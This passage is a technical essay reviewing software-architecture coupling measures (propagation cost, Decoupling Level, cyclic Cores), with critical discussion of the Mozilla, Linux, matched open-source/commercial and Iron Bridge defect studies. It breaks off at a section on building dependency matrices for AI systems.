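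Mo, Cai and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupling Level*, found a pattern like this in 108 open-source projects. Of those with more than 1,000 files, 70% had a propagation cost below 20%, compared with about 48% of the smaller ones. Some of the difference may reflect better structure, which large projects might need to survive. Cai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, still used the measure to study more than 1,200 projects at Google, though Cai and colleagues describe its earlier successes as comparisons between projects of similar size. A simple precaution is to report the average number of components reached as well as the share.

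### Decoupling Level

Mo and colleagues proposed a replacement. Decoupling Level measures how much of a program consists of small modules that programmers can replace independently, and a high value is good. A program first sorts the files into layers. The top layer holds the files that most others rely on, typically interfaces, which fix how other files may use a service without containing the service itself. Files may depend on higher layers but not on lower ones, and the modules within a layer don't depend on each other. Each module then adds to the total:

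```
upper layers:  (files in module / all files)
               × (1 − dependent files in lower layers / all files in lower layers)

last layer:    files in module / all files,
               divided by log₅(files in module) if it has more than 5
```

If nine files each depend on one interface and nothing else, the interface adds nothing to the Decoupling Level, because every file below it depends on it. The other nine files add 10% each, so the Decoupling Level is 90%, while the propagation cost is 19%. In the last layer, a divisor lowers the score for modules of more than five files. A hundred files would score 100% in 25 modules of four, 50% in four modules of 25, and 35% in a single module. Mo and colleagues set the limit at five because modules in 41 projects averaged about three files, and because people can comfortably keep about five things in mind at once.

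They argue that a good measure should remain stable when the architecture has not changed much. For 16 projects, they calculated each measure's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across a series of releases without major restructuring. It averaged 2% for Decoupling Level and 12% for propagation cost. In one commercial product, whose architect confirmed that nothing major had changed over 20 releases, it was 3% for Decoupling Level and 52% for propagation cost.

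They also checked whether each measure moved when the architecture did. For another commercial product they had 29 releases and an architect who could say what had happened:

| Releases | Decoupling Level | Propagation cost | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 1.01 | 45% → 74% | 25% → 12% | Developers restructured a prototype for sale |
| 1.06 to 2.01 | 78% → 68% | 11% → 8% | They took shortcuts to add features |
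| 2.11 to 2.12 | 65% → 48% | 8% → 9% | They began a restructuring but left large cycles in place |
| 2.21 to 3.01 | 48% → 62% | 10% → 6% | They finished removing those cycles |

Mo and colleagues conclude that propagation cost missed the last three events. This is a little unfair, because they looked for movements of 10 percentage points or more, and a measure that stands at 10% can hardly fall that far. Between releases 2.21 and 3.01 it fell by 40% of its value, as it should have. The second event is stronger evidence against the measure, because propagation cost improved while the architecture was getting worse and the number of files fell from 1,523 to 1,086. Propagation cost also gave a false alarm at release 2.19, when developers added a spreadsheet component. It rose from 8% to 10%, but the architect said the new component was isolated and had done no harm.

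The gap is smaller in their last test, which compared 41 projects on six measures of how often programmers had to change the same files. In absolute value, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.77 for Decoupling Level and between 0.53 and 0.68 for propagation cost. Decoupling Level had the stronger correlation on all six measures, but never by more than 0.12, and its inventors designed the test. They warn against relying on it alone. Two commercial products in the top fifth were still hard to maintain, because their interfaces kept changing and some of their dependencies didn't appear in the code. *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018) treats the two measures as complements and reports both for a company's software before and after a restructuring.

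Decoupling Level is unsuitable for very small systems. If four components all depend on one another, they form a single module in a single layer. Since four is below the limit of five, the formula gives 100%, the best possible score, even though the propagation cost is also 100%, the worst possible. For an AI system with a handful of agents, propagation cost is therefore more informative, despite its faults with large codebases.

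### What the extraction tool leaves out

All the measures so far assume the matrix is already known. In practice, a program extracts the dependencies from source code, and missing even one can change the result substantially. The six-component example with its cycle has six links and a propagation cost of 75%. A tool that misses any one of those links will report a figure between 42% and 61%, depending on which link it misses.

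Mo and colleagues used a commercial tool called Understand to extract dependencies from projects in C, C++, C# and Java. They caution that their figures may be inaccurate for systems whose main dependencies don't appear in the source code, such as programs built from separate services that send each other requests. They didn't run a second tool on the same code, so their results can't show how much the tool affects propagation cost.

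A recent experiment with AI-written code shows two ways dependencies can escape measurement. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same sixty changes to two versions of a web application, under several kinds of instruction. When the instructions included a formula for the cost of bad structure, the number of classes that the framework runs without a visible call rose from 3 to about 11 per run in one version. Sagenschneider describes this as complexity leaving the call graph but not the codebase. In the other version, configuration files determine which function follows which. The study measured only the Java code, so it missed about a tenth of what the agent had added, including the connections that defined that version's design.

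The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that propagation cost is sensitive to moderate changes. Sagenschneider compared how much four kinds of instruction changed eleven measures of where code is located. Ten of the measures clearly changed more in the first version than in the second. Propagation cost varied by 17% in the first and 6% in the second, but the uncertainty was so large that the true difference could have been zero or reversed. The experiment had only one application of each kind, so it is a weak test of the measure in general.

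An analyst could instead record which calls happen while the program runs. This finds calls that the framework makes automatically, but misses any code that didn't run during the recording. If F calls A only to handle a rare error, the source code gives a propagation cost of 75%, while a recording of an ordinary day gives 42%. Someone who wants to redesign A needs the 75% figure. The 42% figure is closer to what usually happens in operation, but doesn't cover what happens when the rare error occurs.

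In *Automated Assessment of the Relationship Between Microservice Architectures and Performance*, Avritzer, Janes and colleagues (2026) compared the code structure of microservice applications with their response times under load. Microservices are small programs that run separately and call one another over a network. The team built each matrix from the code, using calls between services and shared data. Systems with a high propagation cost tended to be slower, but with only five systems, four of them releases of the same train-ticket application, the result is a first indication at most.

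The analyst must also decide how to represent shared data, because no tool can make that decision. Suppose five services use one database and have no other links. If the analyst includes the database as a sixth component on which each service depends, the propagation cost is 11 out of 36, or 31%. If the analyst leaves the database out and marks every pair of services as mutually dependent, because each can alter data that the others read, the propagation cost is 100%.

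## How cyclic groups and core-periphery structure are found

Propagation cost is an average, so very different systems can share the same value. The earlier chain of five components has a propagation cost of 60%. A five-component system also has a propagation cost of 60% if three components form a cycle and a fourth depends on the cycle and the fifth.

Those three components form a cyclic group, a set in which each component depends directly or indirectly on all the others. Baldwin and colleagues developed a procedure to find such groups in large systems, which they define as those with more than 300 components, and to decide whether one group dominates.

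### Finding the groups

Take the six-component example with the extra dependency of F on A, and add two components: G, which depends on A, and H, which depends on D. The procedure starts from the visibility matrix, which gives the fan-in and fan-out of each component:

1. Sort the components by fan-in, highest first. Where fan-ins are equal, put the lowest fan-out first.
2. Go down the list and look for neighbours that have the same fan-in and the same fan-out.
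3. For each such set, inspect the part of the visibility matrix that contains only its rows and columns. If every entry is 1, the set is a cyclic group.
4. If some entries are 0, pick any component in the set and take out the others that it reaches. They form a group with it. Repeat this with the rest.
5. Name the largest group the Core.

The second step works because all members of a cyclic group have the same fan-in and fan-out. An outside component that depends on one member depends indirectly on all the others, and whatever one member depends on, they all depend on. But components with the same fan-in and fan-out don't always belong to the same group. In their 2013 working paper, Baldwin and colleagues show a system in which eight components each have a fan-in and fan-out of 2 but form four separate pairs. Such coincidences are rare when the values are in the hundreds and much more likely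 when they are small, so small systems need the third step most.

Here is the DSM of the eight components in sorted order:

| | D | B | F | E | C | A | H | G | Fan-in | Fan-out | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | | | | | | | | | 8 | 1 | Shared |
| **B** | 1 | | | | | | | | 6 | 2 | Shared |
| **F** | | | | | | 1 | | | 5 | 6 | Core |
| **E** | | | 1 | | | | | | 5 | 6 | Core |
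| **C** | | | | 1 | | | | | 5 | 6 | Core |
| **A** | | 1 | | | 1 | | | | 5 | 6 | Core |
| **H** | 1 | | | | | | | | 1 | 2 | Peripheral |
| **G** | | | | | | 1 | | | 1 | 7 | Control |

F, E, C and A have the same two values and all reach one another, so they are the Core. The only mark above the diagonal is F's dependency on A, which closes the cycle.

Programmers usually find cyclic groups with a faster method that doesn't need the visibility matrix. The algorithm in Tarjan's *Depth-First Search and Linear Graph Algorithms* (1972) follows dependencies from one component to the next, numbers each component on first arrival, and backs up at dead ends. It also tracks the lowest number that the search can get back to from each component. Starting from A, it numbers A, B and D as 1, 2 and 3. D depends on nothing, so neither D nor B is part of a cycle. The search backs up to A and goes on to C,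 E and F, which become 4, 5 and 6. F depends on A, so the lowest number that C, E and F can get back to is 1, and the four components form a group.

The search follows each dependency only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of components plus the number of dependencies. For a program of a thousand files with five dependencies each, it takes roughly 6,000 steps, compared with a billion for Warshall's algorithm.

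### Four positions around the Core

The last column of the table gives each component's position relative to the Core. Baldwin and colleagues define the positions by comparing fan-in and fan-out with the values that all Core members share:

| Position | Fan-in | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | at least the Core's | below the Core's |
| Core | the Core's | the Core's |
| Peripheral | below the Core's | below the Core's |
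| Control | below the Core's | at least the Core's |

Typically, the Core depends on Shared components, Control components depend on the Core, and Peripheral components have neither relationship with the Core. A change to a Shared component can therefore reach the Core and, through it, the Control components, but a change to a Control component can't reach the Core. Peripheral components may still have some dependencies. For example, H depends on D.

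An early release of the Mozilla browser suite had 561 files in its Core. That was 33% of the system and 16 times the size of the next largest cyclic group. It also had 225 Shared files, 448 Control files and about 450 Peripheral ones. Each Core file therefore had a fan-in of 561 + 448 = 1,009 and a fan-out of 561 + 225 = 786. (Baldwin and colleagues print the fan-out as 768, apparently with two digits swapped.)

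These counts also set a minimum for the propagation cost. Each of the 1,009 files in the Core and Control groups reaches all 786 files in the Core and Shared groups, which fills 1,009 × 786 entries, or 28%, of the 1,684 × 1,684 visibility matrix. Core files reaching one another account for only 11%, so much of the Core's effect on propagation cost comes from the Control files that reach it and the Shared files it reaches.

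The same arithmetic works for the web. *Graph structure in the web*, by Broder, Kumar and colleagues, analysed 203 million pages from a May 1999 crawl. About 56 million could all reach one another by following links. Another 44 million or so led into this core, a similar number could be reached from it, and most of the rest had no path to or from it. If a link counts as a dependency, these are the Core, Control, Shared and Peripheral groups. The roughly 100 million pages in the core or leading into it should then be able to reach the roughly 100 million in the core or reachable from it, which is (100 × 100) / (203 × 203), or 24%, of all possible pairs. The paper reports the same figure for the chance that a path leads from one random page to another, so very few pairs can be connected only by paths that avoid the core.

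Broder and colleagues defined their groups by tracing links. Baldwin and colleagues instead compare fan-in and fan-out values, which can mislabel components when the Core is small. For example, a system might have a chain of five components and a separate pair that depend on each other, with one of the pair also depending on the last component in the chain. The pair is the Core, with a fan-in of 2 and a fan-out of 3. The first component in the chain has a fan-in of 1 and a fan-out of 5, so it is labeled Control even though it doesn't depend on the pair. The middle component in the chain has a fan-in and fan-out of 3 and fits none of the four definitions. Two more searches from any Core member, one along the dependencies and one against them, would avoid both errors.

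### Why direct links do not reveal the Core

Baldwin and colleagues compared this Mozilla release with a large commercial program. The two had similar levels of direct coupling, 5.39 for Mozilla and 4.86 for the commercial program, by a standard measure that Chidamber and Kemerer introduced in 1994. But the Core contained 33% of Mozilla's files and only 3.5% of the commercial program's.

In the original six-component example, making F depend on either D or A adds one link, but only the dependency on A creates a cyclic group. Counting links therefore can't distinguish the two systems.

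In their larger sample, Baldwin and colleagues found no reliable shortcut for predicting whether a program had a dominant Core. They tried the number of files, directories and lines of code, the average number of dependencies per file, and the appearance of a DSM with its files sorted by directory.

### The classification and its thresholds

Once the analyst knows the sizes of the cyclic groups, three tests classify the system, in this order:

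1. If the Core contains less than 4% of the components, the system is hierarchical.
2. Otherwise, if the Core is not at least 1.5 times as large as the next largest cyclic group, the system is multi-core.
3. Otherwise, the system is borderline if the Core contains between 4% and 6% of the components, and core-periphery if it contains more than 6%.

So a program of 1,000 files with cyclic groups of 80 and 60 files is multi-core, because 80 is less than 1.5 × 60. If the second group had 50 files, the program would be core-periphery.

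The four positions are less useful in multi-core systems because they are defined relative to one cyclic group. Open Office, a suite that includes a word processor and a spreadsheet program, has several large cyclic groups that correspond to its applications. When positions are defined relative to the largest group, 82% of the files fall in the periphery, including those in the second and third largest groups. For hierarchical and multi-core systems, Baldwin and colleagues therefore suggest comparing each component's fan-in and fan-out with the system medians instead.

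The size thresholds lie one percentage point on either side of 5%. Baldwin and colleagues chose them after plotting the Core's share of the system against system size for every release in their sample. The share ranged from under 5% to 75% in small programs but clustered around 5% in large ones, except for the operating system Open Solaris, whose Core was about a quarter of the system. They also point out that 5% of a program with 6,000 files is 300 files, which is a lot of code to keep consistent.

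Neither reason shows that anything changes in a system when its Core passes 5%. The midpoint describes where large programs in one sample fell, and Baldwin and colleagues say that other settings may need different values. In their working paper, they call the boundaries "necessarily arbitrary". They also express surprise at how many systems were borderline, but a midpoint placed inside a cluster is bound to have many systems close to it. The percentages also mean something different in small systems. In a system with 33 components or fewer, any two that depend on each other make up more than 6% of the total.

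To test this choice, Baldwin and colleagues tried a midpoint of 10% with a margin of two points. They report that GnuCash, Abiword and Apache moved from borderline to hierarchical, that Chrome and Linux moved from core-periphery to borderline, and that the others stayed the same. These results don't match their own rule. With these values, any system whose Core is below 8% is hierarchical, which includes Chrome at 6.2%, Linux at 7.4% and Open Office at 4.7%. Six of the 17 applications would therefore change category, all to hierarchical. Raising the 1.5-times threshold to 2 changed no classification, because the largest group was usually much larger than the second.

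### The core in social network analysis

The term "core-periphery" already had another meaning when Baldwin and colleagues adopted it. Borgatti and Everett (1999), in *Models of core/periphery structures*, looked for a densely linked centre in networks of people, journals or animals. *Community-level core-periphery structures in collaboration networks* (2025) says their approach is still one of the most widely used.

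The ideal core-periphery network has a link between every pair of core members and no links between peripheral members. The recommended version of this model ignores links between the core and the periphery. A program tries different ways of dividing the network into core and periphery, and keeps the division for which the actual links correlate best with the ideal. For citations among social work journals, the best correlation was 0.86.

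This method uses only direct links, and their direction has little effect. Reversing a single link never changes the correlation, because the ideal pattern is symmetrical, whereas reversing a single dependency can create or destroy a cyclic group. When Borgatti and Everett kept the direction of citations, one journal did drop out of the core, because it cited most of the core but received only one citation. Keeping the direction had this effect because two journals that cite each other then count as having two links.

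Suppose a system has eight components. K depends on L, M and N; L depends on M and N; and M depends on N. The other four, W, X, Y and Z, depend on K, L, M and N respectively. If we ignore the direction of the dependencies, the system fits the core-periphery ideal exactly, with K, L, M and N as the core. But the system has no cycle, so engineers could design it in the order N, M, L, K, followed by the other four.

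Reversing one dependency so that N depends on K turns K, L, M and N into a cyclic group with half the system's components, which engineers have to design together. The method of Borgatti and Everett gives the same result as before. Keeping the directions of the dependencies doesn't distinguish the two systems either, because the best correlation is then 0.58 for both.

The two approaches also disagree about a ring of eight components in which each depends on the next. The cyclic-group approach places all eight in the Core, but Borgatti and Everett's method finds no convincing centre. Its best answer is any two neighbours, so eight different cores fit equally well.

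| System of eight components | Largest cyclic group | Borgatti and Everett's core | Correlation, direction ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| K depends on N | none | K, L, M, N | 1.00 |
| N depends on K | K, L, M, N | K, L, M, N | 1.00 |
| Ring | all eight | any two neighbours | 0.33 |

In the first two systems, K, L, M and N are also the components with the most links. *Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network* (2017) argues that, in general, a core of this kind reveals little beyond how many links each node has. It could still help an engineer find the most connected parts of a system, but it doesn't show which parts engineers have to design together.

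Borgatti and Everett also had no significance test for the cores their program found. An ordinary test would always give a significant result, for the same reason that a high modularity Q is weak evidence. A cyclic group doesn't need such a test, because the dependencies either form a cycle or they don't.

But cyclic groups of the same size, including Cores, can take very different amounts of work to break up. Removing N's dependency on K, or any other single dependency in the ring, eliminates the cyclic group. If four components instead all depended directly on one another, the group would survive the loss of any single dependency.

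The "bow-tie" described by network scientists is much closer to Baldwin and colleagues' Core. Elliott, Chiu and colleagues (2020) define it in *Core–periphery structure in directed networks*. Its centre is the largest cyclic group, and its two sides are the nodes that lead into that group and the nodes that the group leads to. Broder and colleagues found that the web has this shape. *Structure and dynamics of core-periphery networks* (2013) treats the bow-tie as the core-periphery structure of directed networks, so the term "core-periphery" covers both a dense centre and a cyclic one.

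Even methods that look for a dense centre often disagree. *A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (Gallagher, Young and Foucault Welles, 2020) compares Borgatti and Everett's method with k-core decomposition, which splits a network into layers by repeatedly removing the nodes with the fewest links. Across a large public collection of networks, the median distance between the two results was about a third of the maximum possible. For software networks, the two methods almost always produced very different divisions.

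## What comparisons of software codebases found

Researchers have tested these measures on real software by comparing programs that do similar jobs and by checking whether programmers have more trouble with files in the Core than with other files.

### Linux and Mozilla

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin made the first comparison, between the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser, to see whether different ways of organising the work went with different designs. Linus Torvalds released Linux in 1991, and volunteers around the world went on to develop it. It is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. The company Netscape wrote Mozilla with its own staff and opened it to outside programmers in 1998.

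The study compared versions of Linux and Mozilla of similar size, since both clustered cost and propagation cost vary with size. In the working-paper version, a Linux release with 1,678 files had a propagation cost of 5.16%, compared with 17.35% for an April 1998 release of Mozilla with 1,684 files. A change to a randomly chosen file could therefore reach about 87 files in Linux and 292 in Mozilla. Linux had more direct dependencies than Mozilla, so the difference came from how the dependencies formed chains.

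However, the gap might be explained by the different jobs the two programs do. An operating system includes many drivers, each written for a particular device, and most drivers don't depend on one another. In one later version of Linux, the drivers directory held 1,051 of the 2,419 files.

### The Mozilla redesign

A redesign of Mozilla in late 1998 avoids part of this problem because the browser can be compared with its own earlier version. The developers wanted to make the code more modular so that outsiders could contribute more easily. Propagation cost fell from 17.35% to 2.78%, which was lower than in Linux. In a second matched pair of versions, it fell from 18.00% to 3.80%. The published paper concludes that the new design was significantly more modular than both the old one and Linux. In their summary for managers in *Management Insights* (2006), MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin more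 cautiously call the redesigned browser comparable to the open-source product.

The browser's basic job stayed the same, so that job can't have required a propagation cost of 17%. But the developers also removed a lot of code. Later data from Baldwin and colleagues imply that Mozilla had about 2,300 files just before the redesign and 1,508 just after. The Core shrank proportionally more, from 680 files to 223, but some of the improvement may be due to deleted features.

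Baldwin and colleagues also show how the four positions changed between April and December 1998:

| Position | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13% | 3% |
| Core | 33% | 15% |
| Peripheral | 27% | 36% |
| Control | 27% | 46% |

The Core and Control files, which all depend on the Core, made up 60% of the program before the redesign and 61% after it, so a change to a Core file could still reach about as much of the program. The redesign improved the program by reducing the number of files with such a wide reach. The share of files in the Core or Shared groups, where a change could spread to at least 60% of the program, fell from 46% to 18%.

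These percentages also imply a propagation cost of at least 61% × 18%, or 11%, for the redesigned browser, about four times the 2.78% in the original study. For the April version, the implied minimum is 28%, compared with 17.35% in the original study. The most likely reason is that the original study counted only function calls, while Baldwin and colleagues also counted definitions of class methods and links between classes and their subclasses. Both datasets show a large improvement, but by the broader count the redesigned Mozilla was still fairly tightly coupled.

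### Five matched pairs

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication patterns. MacCormack and colleagues call this the mirroring hypothesis. If it is correct, programmers who work side by side for one employer will write tightly coupled programs, and volunteers who rarely meet will write modular ones.

To test this, MacCormack and colleagues looked for pairs of programs of similar size and function, one from each kind of organisation. They considered only successful open-source projects with at least 300 files, because many smaller projects have just one or two developers. Commercial code was harder to get, since firms treat it as a trade secret. MyBooks, a personal finance program, was the only product in the sample that had stayed closed. For four others, they used code that a firm had written and later made public. The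 last, Berkeley DB, was always open source, but its few programmers worked closely together. The study therefore compares ways of working more than licences.

The table shows the propagation costs, along with the Core sizes that Baldwin and colleagues later calculated for the same pairs. In each pair, the open-source product comes first.

| Products | Propagation cost | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance: GnuCash, MyBooks | 7.7%, 47.1% | 3.4%, 69.6% |
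| Word processor: Abiword, StarWriter | 8.3%, 41.8% | 6.1%, 46.1% |
| Spreadsheet: Gnumeric, StarCalc | 23.6%, 54.3% | 25.8%, 57.3% |
| Operating system: Linux, XNU | 7.2%, 24.8% | 6.3%, 28.0% |
| Database: MySQL, Berkeley DB | 11.3%, 43.2% | 7.7%, 48.8% |

In every pair, the open-source product had the lower propagation cost and the smaller Core. MacCormack and colleagues also compared a larger version of Linux with Solaris, an operating system from Sun Microsystems, and found propagation costs of 7.2% for Linux and 22.6% for Solaris. On average, a change to one file could affect about 480 files in Linux and 2,700 in Solaris. Because Solaris had almost twice as many files as Linux, they added XNU, the kernel of Apple's Mac OS X, to the comparison.

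Across the pairs, the commercial product's propagation cost was 2.3 to 6.1 times that of its open-source counterpart. The paper's abstract mentions a factor of eight, but no pair differs by that much. As with Linux and Mozilla, the number of direct dependencies was a poor guide to propagation cost. Gnumeric had a higher density of direct dependencies than StarCalc (1.6% against 1.4%) but less than half the propagation cost.

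If each product in a pair were equally likely to have the lower propagation cost, the open-source product would win all five comparisons about 3% of the time. MacCormack and colleagues got far smaller probabilities by comparing the individual files within each pair. Their test treats the files as independent observations, but all members of a Core have the same fan-in and fan-out by definition. It is more realistic to count the evidence as five pairs, and even these are not fully independent, since StarWriter and StarCalc came from the same company's office suite.

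### How file length and choice of release affect the pairs

The commercial finance program, word processor and database had files about 2.5 times as long as those in their open-source counterparts. These three pairs also had the largest differences in propagation cost, with ratios of 6.1, 5.1 and 3.8. Where the files were of similar length, the ratios were between 2.3 and 3.4. Long files can inflate propagation cost, as in the earlier example of storing functions A and F together. MacCormack and colleagues doubt that file length influenced the overall result, because commercial files weren't longer in every pair. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of the result, but file length may have exaggerated the size of the difference.

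The choice of release also affects the comparison. GnuCash's Core once grew from 13 files to 70, about 30% of the program. In release 1.7.1 the program almost doubled, from 232 files to 449, but the Core shrank to 16. The matched pair uses a release from after this change. An earlier release would still have favoured GnuCash, but by much less. Volunteer projects can evidently develop large Cores and later shrink them, as Apache, an open-source web server, also had a Core of 12% to 14% until a redesign cut it to 4%.

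The commercial products changed as well. The Core of MyBooks fell from 69.6% of 471 files in a version from the early 1990s to 27.7% of 2,434 files in a later version. The Core roughly doubled in size while the program grew fivefold. A single release is therefore weak evidence about the organisation that developed it, particularly when the program is small.

### Which way the influence runs

Gnumeric had by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source products, so MacCormack and colleagues checked who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the recorded changes, and nine people had made about 90%. In Apache, the busiest contributor made less than 7%. Gnumeric was open source, but a small team did most of the work, which fits the mirroring hypothesis.

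It also fits the opposite explanation, that the design shaped the organisation. Gnumeric had more than 50 contributors in its early years but later only 10 to 15 a year. MacCormack and colleagues suggest in a footnote that its tightly integrated design may have driven people away, because a newcomer had to understand so much of the program before changing anything.

The same problem affects the whole comparison, because the sample includes only successful open-source projects. Perhaps volunteers are no better than employees at writing modular code, but projects with tangled code never attract enough volunteers to succeed. MacCormack and colleagues describe such a selection process themselves, and Baldwin and Clark argue in *Management Insights* that modular code attracts more voluntary effort. Designers may also choose modularity because they hope to attract contributors, as Mozilla's developers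 did. The matched pairs can't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show that spreading a team across the world would make its code more modular.

Programming language is unlikely to explain the differences between the products, since all of them were in C or C++. Size is also an unlikely explanation, at least for the pairs with similar numbers of files. Function is only partly ruled out, because MacCormack and colleagues never tested whether two products of similar size had the same features.

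Age is a more serious concern, because open-source projects often start when a type of product is already mature, and their developers can learn from earlier products. GnuCash, for example, began in 1997, several years after the version of MyBooks in the sample. Linux and Solaris are a better comparison in this respect, because they appeared within about a year of each other and both drew on Unix.

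The original architects might also have determined the design. Torvalds's first version of Linux had only 45 components, and his early decisions may have made the later growth possible. By about 2011, other people had written 95% of the code, so the organisation had plenty of time to influence the design. The redesigns of Mozilla and Apache are further evidence that early decisions can be changed later.

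### How common a large Core is

Baldwin and colleagues extended the work to 1,286 releases of 17 applications. They classified 67% of the releases as core-periphery, 25% as borderline, 7% as hierarchical and 0.5% as multi-core. The Core contained between 1% and 75% of the files, with a median of 9% and a mean of 16%.

These percentages are shares of releases, most of which come from a few programs. Linux accounts for 544 of the 1,286 releases, and Linux, Gnumeric, GnuCash and the file-sharing system OpenAFS together account for 72%. Successive releases of a program are usually very similar, so the sample is effectively much smaller than 1,286. All six multi-core releases are versions of Open Office.

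Counting only the last release of each application gives similar results, with eleven core-periphery, three borderline, two hierarchical and one multi-core. But Baldwin and colleagues chose large, widely used programs whose code they could get, and they say the sample is neither random nor representative. It shows that successful programs can have a dominant Core, but not how common such Cores are in software generally or whether unsuccessful programs have larger ones.

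Programs with the same function often had very different Cores:

| Operating system, last release | Files | Files in the Core | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 8,414 | 621 | 7.4% |
| Darwin | 5,685 | 939 | 16.5% |
| Open Solaris | 12,949 | 3,310 | 25.6% |

An operating system evidently doesn't need a quarter of its files to depend on one another. This doesn't show whether Open Solaris gained anything from those dependencies, such as speed. MacCormack and colleagues point out that commercial developers may accept tighter coupling to improve performance, and that there is little evidence about how large the drawbacks of modularity are.

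Baldwin and colleagues found that the 118 Core files in Linux 2.3.39 were spread over eight of the ten top-level directories, which group files by subject. The Core included more than half of the memory-management files, but also 18 of the 1,051 driver files and 4 of the 279 networking files. A programmer who edited one of those four networking files might not realise that the change could affect memory management.

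Core size followed no general pattern as programs grew. In eight applications the Core's share of the program stayed roughly constant, in three it declined steadily, and in two it increased. The remaining four, Apache, GnuCash, Linux and Mozilla, had sudden breaks. After its 1998 redesign, Mozilla grew from 1,508 files to 3,405 while its Core grew only from 223 to 269. A second sharp drop followed, which Baldwin and colleagues could not explain.

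### Core files and defects

A large Core could be harmless if programmers learned to work around it. In *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, Daniel Sturtevant (2013) tested this at a software company, using the pseudonym Iron Bridge for it. He matched the position of each file in the company's main product with records of who had changed it and why. The data covered eight releases and included 94,364 observations, each of one file in one release.

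Large files and files that programmers often edit will have more bug fixes wherever they are in the system. The statistical model therefore controlled for a file's length, its age, the number of changes unrelated to bugs, and the release. It also controlled for the McCabe score, a standard measure of the number of separate paths through a piece of code, which is high for functions with many branches. For a file of average length, age and activity, the model predicted these numbers of bug fixes per release:

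| McCabe score | Peripheral | Shared | Control | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Core files needed 3.4 times as many fixes as otherwise similar peripheral files. A high McCabe score roughly doubled the number of fixes, so a file's position in the system mattered at least as much as the complexity of its own code. Together, the two effects produced an eightfold difference, though even in the worst group the model predicted only about one fix per file every two releases.

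Control files needed more fixes than Shared ones, which suggests that depending on many files is riskier for a file than having many files depend on it. Direct dependencies followed the same pattern: the number of files that a file used directly significantly predicted fixes, while the number that used it directly generally did not. Sturtevant left these two counts out of the main model because they overlap heavily with fan-in and fan-out visibility, but he reports that the Core still stood out when he included them. This is important support for the whole method, because counting direct dependencies is much simpler than finding cyclic groups.

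The study does not prove that being in the Core causes defects. The hardest parts of the program may have ended up there, and length and McCabe scores measure difficulty only crudely. Programmers may also notice faults sooner in files that much of the program depends on. A stronger test would follow the same files through a redesign that moved them out of the Core.

### Productivity and staff turnover

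Sturtevant also examined how much code developers wrote. The most productive quarter wrote about ten times as much as the least productive quarter, so comparing Core programmers with peripheral ones would mostly have reflected differences between the people in each group. He instead compared each developer's output across releases, using 478 observations of 178 developers. The model for overall output controlled for experience, management duties, and the shares of work done in new files, on bugs, and in files with high McCabe scores.

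For a typical developer, it predicted these numbers of lines added or deleted per release:

| Type of work | None in the Core | All in the Core | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features and other tasks only | 10,655 | 6,083 | −43% |
| Usual mixture | 5,359 | 3,594 | −33% |
| Bug fixes only | 2,815 | 1,567 | −44% |

Sturtevant's headline figure is a 50% drop in productivity. The three predictions are all smaller, but he argues that the true loss is greater than predicted, because Core files have more bugs and fixing bugs produces fewer lines of code than writing features. This is plausible, but the 50% figure is an estimate.

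Extreme cases also make the effect look larger than a company could expect from a redesign. Developers at Iron Bridge wrote about 70% of their lines in the Core, and a realistic redesign might reduce that to 50%. Sturtevant speculates that this would raise output by 10%, but his own predictions give an increase of 8%, from 4,043 lines to 4,373.

Lines of code are a questionable measure of productivity. A careful five-line change in the Core might be worth more than 500 lines of a minor feature, so if the Core attracts such work, developers there may write fewer lines without producing less value. Comparing developers with themselves controls for differences in skill, but not for differences in the tasks they receive.

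The staff turnover results are the most striking, but also the least reliable. Sturtevant followed 108 developers through the eight releases and for up to four years afterwards. Those who left had written an average of 87% of their lines in the Core, compared with 71% for those who stayed. After controlling for experience, productivity, management duties and type of work, the predicted chance of leaving was 2% for developers who never worked in the Core and 31% for those who worked only there.

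Only 17 people left, however, and the model used seven variables to explain their departures. The 95% interval for the higher prediction runs from 15% to 51%, and the lower prediction could be as high as 14%. The data also don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. Sturtevant suggests that managers may blame programmers for delays caused by the architecture, which would be a good reason to study the question in a larger company.

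### Evidence from other systems

Sturtevant's study covers only one company, but other studies have found similar patterns in defects. Baldwin and colleagues mention a thesis by Andrei Akaikine on another firm's code, which also found that defect density and the time needed to fix defects differed between the four positions. MacCormack and Sturtevant (2016), in *Technical Debt and System Architecture*, compared two systems with more than 20,000 components each, one core-periphery and the other hierarchical. In both, the most tightly coupled components required significantly more defect-related work than the peripheral ones.

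In *Visualizing and Measuring Software Portfolio Architectures* (2014), Lagerström, Baldwin and colleagues applied the method to all the software of a biopharmaceutical company. The matrix had 407 components, including business units, applications, servers and databases, with 1,157 dependencies between them. The Core contained 32% of the components. Membership in the Core was a significant predictor of the cost of changing an application, and a better one than earlier measures of coupling. The evidence comes from a single company, but the components were whole programs and databases instead of source files, so the company's software is closer to an AI system assembled from existing models, tools and memory stores.

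## How to build the matrix for an AI system

The biopharmaceutical company's matrix shows that a component can be a whole program, but somebody had to find 1,157 dependencies to fill it in. This work is slow by hand. *Retrieval Augmented (Knowledge Graph), and Large Language Model-Driven Design Structure Matrix (DSM)* (Bank and Herber, 2026) reports that a matrix for a Xerox printing system with 84 components took 140 person-hours, and one for a Pratt & Whitney jet engine took four months of a doctoral student's time. The work is easier for AI systems because programmers usually write the connections between agents, tools and memory stores into source code, where another program can find them.

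### Reading the connections from source code

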